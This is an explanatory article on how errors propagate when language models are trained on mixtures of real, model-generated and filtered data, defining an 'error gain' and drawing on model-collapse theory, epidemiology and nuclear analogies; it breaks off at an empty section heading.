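# Do errors grow or shrink when AI models are trained on a mix of real, model-made and partly checked data?

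## What do "subcritical" and "supercritical" mean for a model trained on its own output?

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit a very large collection of examples. For years, nearly all of those examples were web pages, books and code written by people. Developers now add a lot of text written by earlier models. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a study by the company Pleias and several European universities, many recent major releases rely on existing text that models have reworded.

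A mistake in one model can end up in the training data of the next. Whether such mistakes die out or spread depends on the error gain, which is the average number of additional errors in the next model for each additional error in this one. The process is subcritical if the gain is below 1, so additional errors fade, and supercritical if it is above 1, so they grow until something limits them.

Forecasters of AI progress care about this number because good human text may be running short. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) both take this concern from a 2024 analysis by Villalobos and others. Developers can keep replacing scarce human data with model output if errors fade, but only up to a limit if errors multiply.

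### One generation of the loop

A generation is one pass of the loop, in which a model produces data, developers filter it, and a successor trains on what remains. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes most of one generation. The model has 550 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its pretraining, the long first stage of learning, used 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

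The pass begins with real data, meaning data that people made or recorded from the world. NVIDIA's engineers used web pages, academic texts, Wikipedia and legal documents, and added 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub. The largest category in the mix, with about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second, already combines filtered human web pages with synthetic ones. Models can also help select the human data. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value by a classifier trained on labels from a Llama model.

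Next, a model generates candidates. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, including attempts at a problem that were kept because they passed a check. (Li and colleagues use "synthetic" more broadly, for any training signal from an automated pipeline, and point out that it does not mean "fake".) Developers use synthetic data because it can improve a model's performance. For one of its datasets, NVIDIA extracted factual statements from a copy of Wikipedia and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models turn each statement, given with its context, into a quiz question. NVIDIA then added these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of training for a smaller model, and its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40.24 to 50.16.

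Many of the generators in NVIDIA's pipeline came from other developers, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and OpenAI, so "its own output" is a loose phrase. Errors can pass from one model family to another, as well as from earlier to later models within a family.

A grader then accepts or rejects each candidate automatically. Some graders are checkers, which are ordinary programs such as test suites. When models wrote code for NVIDIA's graphics chips, the engineers compiled each candidate, tested its numerical results, threw out the failures and kept the fastest of the rest. Other graders are trained models. For questions about US federal regulations, a Qwen model judged whether each answer was correct. In its description of the Wikipedia quiz questions, NVIDIA mentions no check of the answers.

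*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a study of how AI agents should hand limited permissions to their helper agents, used a model, GLM-5.2, to grade 4,413 records of agents at work. GLM-5.2 found at least one error in 1,542 of them, or 35%, and the researchers kept the other 2,871 for training. To see how much the choice of grader matters, they had a second model, GPT-6 Sol, judge a random 100 records from the unfiltered set, and the two models agreed on 91% of the decisions. This agreement doesn't show how many of the 2,871 records are wrong, because both models could miss the same errors.

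After the grader has accepted items, people audit a random or chosen sample of them. NVIDIA did something close to this with safety dialogues translated into six languages. A program translated each dialogue back into English and dropped those that differed too much from the original, about 10–15% per language. Staff then reviewed the highest- and lowest-scoring translations. This is a sensible way to check whether the filter works, but a sample from the two extremes cannot give the error rate of the translations in between.

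An audit can also uncover an error class, a kind of mistake with a common cause. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's account of an earlier and smaller model, gives an example. In internal audits, human readers found a few answers in which the generating models sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The engineers then wrote keyword filters for phrases such as "our values" and removed every match from the whole dataset.

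Then the developers train the successor. After pretraining, NVIDIA fine-tuned its model on example answers and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. It also trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models, whose token-by-token scores guided the main model. Some of the second-round teachers started as copies of the main model from the end of the first round, so even within a single release, the main model learned partly from versions of itself.

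In the last step, NVIDIA published the model, its training data and the grader from its chat training. Any other developer can now use them to write or judge training data for the next generation of models.

Li and colleagues call a loop closed when nothing from outside the model corrects it, and open when some independent signal does, such as a test suite, a fixed set of criteria or fresh human data. Researchers expect closed loops to lead to model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity that sets in when models train repeatedly on model output. Current pipelines are mostly open, at least by design. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes one that only rewords existing web pages and then mixes the results with original web data. The Pleias team similarly built its synthetic collection from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Loops can be more or less open, and working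 out how open one must be to keep errors down requires tracking the errors themselves.

### One wrong date over two generations

Suppose an encyclopedia article correctly says that work on a small-town bridge began in 1913 and that the bridge opened in 1931. A model that writes quiz questions from the article confuses the two years and answers "When did the bridge open?" with 1913. This example is invented, but such an error could happen in a step like NVIDIA's Wikipedia question writing.

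The item has the right format. The grader doesn't have the article, so it accepts 1913 as a plausible year for a bridge. If people audit one accepted item in a hundred, they have a 1% chance of seeing this one. So the wrong date goes into the training set, alongside the original article, which has the right date.

The date the successor learns depends on how often each one appears in its training data. If the bridge is famous, hundreds of human-written pages give 1931, and the quiz item probably does no harm. If the bridge is obscure and the developers had the item reworded several times for variety, the successor may learn 1913 instead.

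*The Future of Facts* (2026) tested how models learn facts of this sort by training open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each paraphrased in ten training sentences. The models could recognise a fact as correct before they could produce it. If larger models learn in the same order, the successor may accept 1913 as a grader before it would give 1913 as an answer. That would weaken the filter before the error is visible in the model's own writing.

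In the second generation, the successor writes a quiz, a short history of the town and a list of bridges older than the First World War, all with the wrong date. The grader rejects one and passes two, and the auditors happen to see neither of those two. The first training set held one wrong item and the second, which is the same size, holds two, so the gain for this error is 2. If the grader had looked up the article, the second set might have held none.

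The gain of a pipeline, usually written G, is an average over many errors, so one bridge is weak evidence of its value. Only additional errors count toward G, meaning those caused by the first model's mistakes. If the second model would have confused the two years anyway because it misread the article, that error should not count.

### Neutrons and infections

The terms come from nuclear chain reactions. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. Some escape the material, and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. If an average of exactly one neutron from each split splits another nucleus, the reaction holds steady, and physicists call it critical. If the average is below one, the reaction is subcritical and dies away, and if it is above one, the reaction is supercritical and grows.

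In the story of the bridge, the three texts with the wrong date correspond to released neutrons, and the grader's rejection corresponds to an absorption. Whether a reaction is subcritical or supercritical depends on how many neutrons cause another fission, not on how many are released. A pipeline can therefore be subcritical even if its model makes many mistakes, as long as the filters and the real data stop enough of them.

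Epidemiologists call the same quantity the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. It depends on the circumstances as much as on the virus. Isolation and vaccination lower it without changing the virus, much as a stricter grader lowers the error gain without changing the model. Even when the number starts above 1, growth eventually stops because the epidemic runs out of people to infect. An error class likewise runs out of questions it can affect.

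Small differences around 1 add up quickly. The table starts from 100 additional errors and multiplies by the gain once per generation.

| Error gain | Additional errors after five generations | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 33 | subcritical |
| 1.0 | 100 | critical |
| 1.2 | about 249 | supercritical |

After one generation, the top and bottom rows are at 80 and 120, a difference that a noisy test could miss. After ten, they are at about 11 and 619. A developer who compares only one model with its predecessor may have trouble telling which row describes the pipeline.

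A subcritical pipeline still contains errors because each generation adds new ones. Similarly, a subcritical reactor gives off neutrons steadily as long as an outside source supplies them. With a gain of 0.8 and 20 new errors per generation, the total number of errors settles at 100.

Errors can also rise from one generation to the next without multiplying. In ongoing work, Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer because it was given no list. They then repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts. Although the responses stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly everything. The process may have been supercritical, but a fixed push towards harshness in every round, with nothing to undo it, would produce the same steady decline at a gain of exactly 1. Telling the two explanations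 apart would require adding errors to one of two otherwise identical runs and counting how many more errors it produces than the other.

### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) applied these words to machines in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", before machine learning was a field. He was answering an objection, which he attributed to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He wrote that one could compare such a machine to a piano string, which responds for a while when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He also compared it to an atomic pile (a nuclear reactor) of less than critical size. An idea that someone puts into the machine is like a neutron that enters the pile from outside and causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

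Turing thought that most human minds are sub-critical and give back, on average, "less than one idea in reply" to each idea they receive. He thought a smallish proportion are super-critical, so that one idea may lead them to a whole theory, and that animal minds are very definitely sub-critical. He asked: "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?" He did not claim to have shown that it can. He admitted having no very convincing positive arguments, and called this passage and the one after it "recitations tending to produce belief".

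Turing's pile analogy describes how a single mind responds to ideas. For Turing, the super-critical state was the interesting one, and the one a builder of thinking machines would hope for. With errors, developers want to stay subcritical, below 1.

### Errors and capabilities

People also use "subcritical" and "supercritical" for a modern version of Turing's question, which is easy to confuse with the one about errors. The modern question is whether gains in capability multiply, with an AI system that helps with AI research making possible a further improvement at least as large, and so on, even as progress gets harder. The capability reproduction number, R_AI, measures this.

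Readers can mistake figures from that debate for the error gain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The factor is above 1, but it measures the speed-up at one moment, not how much of the next speed-up this one will cause. It also has no bearing on whether errors spread.

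The two numbers can also differ. A series of models could get steadily better at programming while still passing on the wrong date for the bridge, and a pipeline that removed every error could still stop improving for lack of computing power or new ideas. What follows mainly covers how errors multiply, and returns to capabilities towards the end.

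## How can the error gain of a mixed pipeline be defined?

In the bridge story, one wrong item became two, and both were easy to count. A developer with millions of training items needs a formula, preferably one with quantities that could be estimated. The error gain is not a standard measure, and the formula below is only a working definition that combines parts of published models. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) described a grader by how often it accepts correct items and how often it accepts wrong ones. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) gave every generation the same share of fresh real data. The method of counting from one generation to the next comes from epidemiology.

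### From one error rate to the next

The formula uses eight quantities. The values in the table are invented, and nobody has measured them in a real pipeline.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | share of the model's answers that are wrong | 0.02 |
| t | share of correct items that the grader accepts | 0.90 |
| f | share of wrong items that the grader accepts | 0.05 |
| a | share of accepted items that people audit | 0.01 |
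| h | chance that an auditor catches an error in an audited item | 0.8 |
| r | share of real data in the training set | 0.2 |
| k | transmission factor: additional errors in the trained model per additional error in its training data | 1.5 |
| b | new errors per generation | left open for now |

Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 980 are right. The grader accepts 5% of the wrong ones, which is one answer, and 90% of the right ones, which is 882. One accepted answer in 883 is therefore wrong, or about 0.11%. In symbols, the error rate among accepted items, q, is

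q = fe / (fe + t(1 − e))

The top of the fraction counts the wrong items that the grader accepts, and the bottom counts everything it accepts.

People then audit 1% of the accepted items and catch 80% of the errors they come across. They remove 0.8% of all the errors and leave 99.2%, which is the factor (1 − ah). (Taking items out also makes the set slightly smaller, but the effect is negligible when errors are rare.) Because a fifth of the training set is real data, the synthetic items make up only the remaining share, 1 − r. Training then turns errors in the data into errors in the model at the rate k, and each generation adds some new errors of its own:

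next e ≈ k(1 − r)(1 − ah)q + b

With the values in the table, the inherited part comes to about 0.13%, down from 2%.

The transmission factor k is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If k is 1, the model makes errors in exact proportion to those in its training data. It can be lower if correct items outnumber wrong ones on the same question. It can be higher because a model that picks up a flawed way of handling dates from a few programs may use it in every program that contains a date. Repetition can also raise k. *Break Step* (2026), a study of models that train on their own samples, cites earlier research in which a small repeated part of the training data hurt a model more than its share of the text would suggest.

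The term b covers every error that doesn't descend from an error in the previous model. These include mistakes in the real data, such as a human author getting the bridge's date wrong, and mistakes from the training process itself. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists four sources of error that arise in each round, including limited training data and cutting a continuous process into separate steps. Another of the four, ending the noise removal slightly early, is enough by itself to make successive models drift away from the real data. A developer should therefore not expect b to be zero.

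The grader's two rates also appear in other work, but they don't always mean the same thing. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) describes a filter by how often it wrongly rejects real items and how often it wrongly accepts synthetic ones. Because that filter is meant to detect where an item came from, it could accept a human mistake and reject a correct synthetic answer. Its rates therefore cannot replace t and f without a further test.

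### Two kinds of error in the same pipeline

When e is small, nearly everything the grader accepts is correct. The bottom of the fraction for q is then close to t, and q is close to (f/t)e. The equation for the next generation becomes

next e ≈ Ge + b, where G = k(1 − r)(1 − ah)f/t

The last factor, f/t, is the share of wrong items that pass the grader divided by the share of correct items that pass. In the example, the other factors multiply to 1.19. For an error that the grader usually recognises, such as a sum that doesn't add up, f/t is 0.05/0.90, so G is about 0.07. Of a hundred additional errors of this kind, about seven reappear in the next generation.

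Now suppose that the grader shares the model's mistake because both learned the same wrong date. It accepts 95% of the wrong items, so f/t is 0.95/0.90 and G is about 1.26. This error class now grows, even though the developers, the audits and the real data are the same as before. To keep G below 1, the grader would have to accept wrong items less than 84% as often as correct ones.

Even 1.26 may be too low. A grader that treats 1913 as the right year would presumably reject some of the answers that give 1931, so t would be lower for questions about this bridge. If the grader accepted only half of the correct answers, the gain would be about 2.3. To calculate G for an error class, a developer therefore has to measure t on the same questions as f, rather than use the grader's general acceptance rate.

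The two classes also show why an average over all errors can mislead. Suppose that 95% of the model's errors are of the kind the grader recognises and 5% are of the kind it shares. In a test on a mixed sample, the grader would accept 9.5% of the wrong items, and the formula would give a gain of about 0.13. Leaving new errors aside, the shared errors make up half of all errors one generation later, and the average gain is then 0.66. In the generation after that, it is about 1.2. The average rises even though the pipeline hasn't changed, because the grader has removed most of the errors it can recognise and left those it accepts. G therefore needs a separate value for each error class.

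### Rising errors with a gain below 1

Dividing one generation's error rate by the previous generation's gives the wrong gain whenever b is not zero.

Take G = 0.6 and b = 0.02. A model with an error rate of 1% passes on 0.6 percentage points and its successor adds 2 new ones, so the rate rises to 2.6%. The following generations reach about 3.6%, 4.1% and 4.5%, and the rate levels off at 5%. A model that starts at 10% goes to 8%, then to 6.8%, and approaches the same 5% from above. This level is the error floor. There, the errors that die out in each generation exactly balance the new ones, which happens when e = Ge + b, or

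error floor = b / (1 − G)

The ratio of successive error rates is G + b/e. In this pipeline it is 2.6 for a model with a 1% error rate, 0.8 for a model at 10% and 1 for a model at the floor. If the ratio were used as the gain, the same pipeline would be classed as supercritical, subcritical or critical depending on when it was measured. If G is 1 or more, there is no floor.

The remedy is again to compare two runs that differ only in their starting error rate. If one starts at 1% and the other at 2%, the next generations are at 2.6% and 3.2%. The new errors cancel out because they are the same in both runs. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.6, so the marginal gain, G, is 0.6.

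The distinction also matters for the term "model collapse". *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines collapse as a long-run error above the starting value. By that definition, the model whose error rose from 1% to 5% has collapsed, even though its gain never exceeded 0.6. The paper's equation has a related form, in which the next model is a function of the current one plus random noise, and the function pulls each model towards whatever the grader treats as true. A pipeline can therefore be stable, in that disturbances fade, and still settle at an error level a developer wouldn't want.

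Khelifa and colleagues derived a similar result for diffusion models. Mixing in real data shrinks the inherited gap between the model and the real data, while imperfect training widens it. If the training error never falls below some positive level, the gap cannot close permanently. Their setup has no grader or audits, so only k and the factor 1 − r remain in the formula for G. Because they measure the gap in squared deviations, inherited error is multiplied by (1 − r)² each generation. At r = 0.2, that factor is 0.64, compared with 0.8 in the formula for G. Two research groups could therefore report different gains for the same pipeline only because they measured error on different scales.

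At the floor, G equals 1 − b/e, or one minus the share of errors that are new. Epidemiologists use this relation for diseases that survive in a country only because travellers keep bringing them in. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimated a reproduction number of 0.79, because 21% of the cases from 2014 to 2016 were imported. A second method, based on the sizes of the outbreaks, gave 0.83. Patients can say whether they have been abroad, but it would be hard to tell whether a language model's error is new or inherited, because a wrong date, for example, carries no record of where the model got it.

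Chance can also push the observed ratio above 1. In December 2014, 40 Californians caught measles at Disneyland, and about 48 cases followed in what was probably the next generation, a ratio of 1.20. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* (Blumberg, Worden and colleagues, 2015) estimated a ratio of 0.47 for the later cases and 0.69 for the outbreak as a whole. The disease was most likely subcritical all along, although the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure, 0.48 to 1.04, extends slightly above 1. The difference between 1.20 and 0.47 was not statistically significant, so the study could not show that transmission had slowed.

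### Several error classes at once

The definition so far covers only errors that produce more of their own class, but in practice errors of one class can also cause errors of another. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that a software function sorts its results will write programs that rely on that order. A successor trained on those programs may learn the same false claim, even if no text in its training data states it.

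Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that spread between age groups or species. In *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010) solve it with a table that has one row and one column for each group. Each entry is the average number of new infections that one infected member of the column's group causes in the row's group. When the table is applied to errors, the diagonal entries are the gains of the separate classes, and the other entries show how much errors in one class add to errors in another.

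Suppose that a pipeline has two error classes, A and B, and no new errors:

next A = 0.3A + 0.1B

next B = 0.2A + 1.1B

It starts with one error per hundred items, and 95% of the errors belong to class A.

| Generation | Class A | Class B | Total errors per hundred items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
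| 4 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The total falls by more than half in two generations, starts to rise in the third, and passes its starting value in the eleventh. A developer who stopped testing after the second generation would have good reason to think that the pipeline was reducing errors.

The number that predicts this is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. After enough generations, the mix of errors stops changing, and every class grows or shrinks by the same factor per generation. The largest eigenvalue is that factor. With two classes, it follows from the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4, and the determinant, 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.31:

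(1.4 + √(1.4² − 4 × 0.31)) / 2 ≈ 1.12

The pipeline is supercritical because 1.12 is above 1, regardless of how the total changes in the first few generations. In the long run, about nine errors in ten belong to class B.

In this example, class B would have grown without any help from A. That need not be so. Suppose that two classes each have a gain of 0.8, and each additional error in one also causes 0.3 errors in the other. The largest eigenvalue is then 1.1. Both classes look safe in separate tests, yet together they multiply. (Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the same kind of matrix for improvements that pass between AI developers.)

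The matrix requires a lot of data because twenty error classes produce 400 entries. Most of these may be close to zero, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the errors. If harmless errors and errors that multiply share a row, the average can again hide the multiplication.

### Answers without a truth to check

The symbols e, t and f only make sense if each item is either right or wrong. That is a reasonable assumption for a date or a sum, but often not for a summary, a joke or a piece of advice. Yi and colleagues make a similar point about their own theory, which measures a model's distance from one true set of parameters. They write that such a single "true model" may not exist for natural language.

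A developer can still choose a reference, such as a written set of criteria or the majority verdict of a fixed panel of people, and count every departure from it as an error. NVIDIA's engineers did something like this when they removed answers that promoted nationalistic narratives, a decision more about how a model should behave than about facts. The gain then measures whether departures from the reference multiply, but not whether the reference is good.

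The reference must stay the same across generations and be independent of the grader. If the grader's verdict defines what is correct, the grader never accepts a wrong item, so f and G are both zero and the pipeline looks safe no matter what the models learn. If the latest verdicts of Li and colleagues' self-trained judge had been the reference, the responses would have seemed to get worse, although they never changed.

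### Losses that no single item shows

Every item in a training set can be correct while the set as a whole is missing something. If a model that writes medical reports stops including rare findings, each report may still fit the common case it describes, so a grader that checks reports one at a time has nothing to reject.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) measured something similar with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. After repeated training on purely synthetic clinical text, perplexity was about 140 times as high for real text as for synthetic text. With 25% real data in the mix, it was still 5.5 times as high. An error rate per item would not have shown that the models had become very good at predicting their own kind of writing and much worse at predicting what doctors write.

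A grader can increase or reduce the variety of a model's output. In the medical study, filtered training raised the perplexity of the models' own output from 1.49 to 1.59, which the researchers read as a sign of greater variety. Yi and colleagues suspect that the grader in their experiments with handwritten digits reduced variety by rejecting too many of the digits that were hard to generate. The difference in perplexity is small, and the two studies used different kinds of data and filters, so we can't tell from them which effect is more common.

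One could count missing cases as errors by making a fixed list of real cases and checking how many the model almost never produces. Comparing two runs would still work, with one run starting from data that lack some of the cases. But the formula would not work, because f is the rate at which a grader accepts wrong items, and a grader cannot accept or reject a report that nobody wrote. Lost diversity therefore needs its own measurement alongside G.

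### Errors that come in batches

The theory of Feng and colleagues assumes that the grader judges each item independently. But real errors often have a common cause, so a single mistake can be repeated across a thousand items. *Break Step* describes a case in which sampling runs that should have differed used the same random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. The runs came out identical, and a model that trained on its own samples learned the resulting pattern.

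Such correlation doesn't have to change the average, but it changes how well the average predicts any one case. Suppose an error usually produces no further errors, but one time in a hundred it gets into a template and produces 120. The gain is 1.2, which is supercritical, yet 99 out of 100 errors vanish after one generation. A developer who followed a handful of them would probably see them all disappear.

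Measles also spreads unevenly, since a few patients infect many people and most infect nobody. When Blumberg and colleagues assumed that transmission was much more uneven than they had estimated, their best estimate of 0.69 stayed the same, but its confidence interval widened from 0.48–1.04 to 0.34–1.71. If training errors also come in batches, a developer would have to follow many separate batches to estimate the gain precisely. Following many items from a few batches would help much less.

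### High error rates

The simple formula for G holds only while errors are rare. The reproduction number in epidemiology has the same restriction. Diekmann and colleagues calculate it for the start of an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible and the infected are too few to change that.

On very hard problems, a model may be wrong 90% of the time. The good grader from the first example accepts 5% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. Of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 of the 900 wrong ones and 90 of the 100 correct ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. The approximation for small e would give 5%. Even if a grader recognises mistakes as well on hard questions as on easy ones, errors can therefore make up a large share of the training data it accepts on the hard ones.

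The transmission factor k cannot stay constant at high error rates either. If every synthetic item in the example were wrong, the formula would give the next model an error rate of 119%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so k has to fall at some point.

In the theory of Feng and colleagues, the change is abrupt. They consider a simple two-label classifier with unlimited synthetic examples. The successor becomes as accurate as the best possible classifier if the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + f/t), and learns the exact opposite of the right labels if the rate is higher. This breakdown point is the error rate at which q reaches one half, so the successor learns whichever label most of the accepted items carry. The breakdown point is about 95% for the good grader in the example and about 49% for the grader that shares the mistake. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of models that learn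 from their own labels, reports a similar result, in which the model can approach the lowest possible error rate if its first labels are wrong less often than some fixed limit.

Below the breakdown point, additional errors do no harm, so k = 0. The k of 1.5 differs mostly because it involves a different kind of error. In the theory, wrong labels are scattered at random among correct ones that bear on the same decision, and with enough data the correct ones outweigh them. If every synthetic item about the bridge repeats a wrong opening date, there are no correct dates among them to outweigh it, and a million correct items about other bridges don't help. Yi and colleagues object to treating synthetic errors as random label noise. In their own model, the errors come from the generator itself, and performance changes smoothly, with no sudden break. Real pipelines probably contain both kinds of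 error, so k, like f/t, needs a separate value for each error class.

### Models without clear generations

Counting by generation is easy when a developer trains a new model from scratch every few months. Some developers instead update a model continuously, which makes it unclear where one generation ends. Errors can then also persist in the model's parameters without passing through training data.

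*Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) gives equations for a system of this type that learns to divide images into labelled regions. A teacher model labels new images, and a student trains on a mix of those labels and reliable ones. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's. If the teacher keeps 99% of its old values at each step and takes 1% from the student, and its labels have half the weight in the student's training, then under these equations 99.5% of the teacher's error carries over to the next step.

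A factor of 0.995 looks nearly critical, but almost all of it is old error that is still sitting in the teacher's parameters. After 100 steps, about 61% of an initial disturbance remains, and after 1,000 steps less than 1%. (In this system the factor can never exceed 1, because the equations contain neither a transmission factor above 1 nor a grader that favours wrong labels.)

Biologists face the same choice when they decide what counts as a birth. Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, use the example of a cell that divides in two with probability p. If both new cells count as newborn, the reproduction number is 2p. If one counts as the surviving mother, who may divide again, the number is p/(1 − p). With p = 0.6, the first method gives 1.2 and the second gives 1.5. They show that the methods always agree on whether the number is above or below 1, and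 therefore on whether the population grows.

The image-labelling system allows the same two ways of counting. Suppose an error that stays in the teacher's parameters counts as a survivor, and only an error that passes through the labels counts as new. Each error then causes 0.5 new ones over its lifetime. The factor per step, which counts both, is 0.995. Both figures are below 1, so the system is subcritical either way. But two developers could report 0.5 and 0.995 for the same model, and their figures would be comparable only if both said what they counted as a new error.

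## How much does real data hold errors down?

Take a pipeline with no grader and no audits. Every synthetic item enters the training set, so f and t are both 1, a is 0, and the error gain reduces to

G = k(1 − r)

If training neither amplifies nor dampens errors (k = 1), a 20% share of real data gives a gain of 0.8, and no real data gives a gain of exactly 1. Most of the theory of model collapse deals with loops like this, and its results seem to conflict. Some papers prove that errors grow without limit, while others prove that they stay bounded or vanish. One proves that a single real data point can prevent collapse.

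### Replacing the data in every generation

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, studied linear regression. The truth is a fixed rule that turns d numbers into a label, and every label contains some random noise. The first model estimates the rule from T real examples. It then labels new examples for the second model, again with noise, the second labels examples for the third, and so on. No real labels enter after the start. The error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the true rule. If T is comfortably larger than d and the noise has variance σ², each generation adds

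σ²d / (T − d)

In one example, d is 300, T is 600 and σ² is 0.04, so every generation adds 0.04 to the error. A final model trained on 1,000 real examples would have an error of about 0.004. If it trains on labels from the tenth generation instead, the error is about 0.40.

The error grows linearly because each model, on average, copies its predecessor's rule, mistakes included, and then adds an independent mistake from its own limited sample. In other words, the gain is 1 and b is constant. If one of two otherwise identical loops started with a larger error, the difference between them would stay the same.

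*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. In the formula for G, exponential growth requires k to be above 1. Ordinary linear regression can't produce it because its estimates are right on average, which fixes k at 1. The straight-line result therefore applies to learners that copy faithfully, and may not apply to a language model that turns one flawed habit into many mistakes.

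More synthetic data slows the growth. Dohmatob and colleagues show that if the second generation gets twice as much data as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of generations, though it still has no upper limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses a less favourable case, in which the estimator errs slightly in the same direction every time. These errors don't partly cancel out as random ones do, so the datasets have to grow faster than the square of the generation number, which makes the hundredth more than 10,000 times the size of the first.

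Too little data causes a different failure. Suppose the labels have no noise, but each model sees only half as many examples as the rule has parameters. Each model then recovers only part of the rule its predecessor learned. The squared size of the learned rule halves in every generation, so about 3% is left after five. Any difference between two such loops also shrinks, which makes the process subcritical. But the loop loses the true rule along with the mistakes, so its error settles at that of a model that always predicts zero.

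### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that new data rarely replace old data, since synthetic text accumulates on the web alongside existing text. They analysed the same kind of regression but trained every model on the original real data plus the output of all earlier models.

Their result is easiest to derive for a model that estimates a single number by averaging. Let eₙ be the error of model n, and uₙ the random sampling error of batch n. Batch 1 is real. Model n − 1 generates batch n, whose average is therefore off by eₙ₋₁ + uₙ. Model n averages all n batches. The first n − 1 of them average out to an error of eₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its estimate. So

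eₙ = ((n − 1)eₙ₋₁ + eₙ₋₁ + uₙ) / n = eₙ₋₁ + uₙ/n

Applied from the start, this gives

eₙ = u₁ + u₂/2 + u₃/3 + … + uₙ/n

The sampling errors are independent, so their average squares add up. If each has an average square of v, the squared error of model n is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, so the squared error stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, however many generations follow. If new data replaced the old, every term in the bracket would be 1 and the sum would be n.

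The bound holds even though the original real data make up only 1% of the training set by the hundredth generation. Accumulating data makes new errors smaller but doesn't reduce old ones, because eₙ₋₁ enters the equation for eₙ at full weight. The sampling error of the real data, u₁, therefore never fades. Similarly, if a fault in training shifts model 9, then model 10 trains on nine batches without the shift and one with it. Model 10 inherits a tenth of the shift, and all later models keep that tenth, so the loop is not subcritical even though its errors are bounded.

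Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. The loss on test stories rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers tested equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. The loss still rose, though more slowly. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a fixed original dataset, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written that dataset. In a test with pictures of faces, the loss rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

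*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression, when samples are large. If each generation's data is added to the earlier data, a model of any generation is at least as accurate as one fitted to about 61% (6/π²) of the original real data. If new data replaces the old, the tenth model is only as accurate as one fitted to 10% of the original real data.

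Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with each generation, so Dey and Donoho also simulated models that train on a random sample of it, always the same size as the original dataset. Over 100 generations the error seemed to level off somewhere above 1.645, but they couldn't tell whether it was still climbing slowly. *Collapse or Thrive* compares three ways of using the data, including in fine-tuning language models, and likewise supports the view that developers can contain collapse by managing their data.

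These guarantees depend on the type of model. According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), models fitted by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the data most probable) can avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The paper also gives examples where those assumptions fail and the same method collapses arbitrarily quickly on accumulated data, though it would learn the true distribution from enough real data. These examples are artificial, and large neural networks could well meet neither the conditions that guarantee safety nor those that produce collapse.

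### Adding fresh real data

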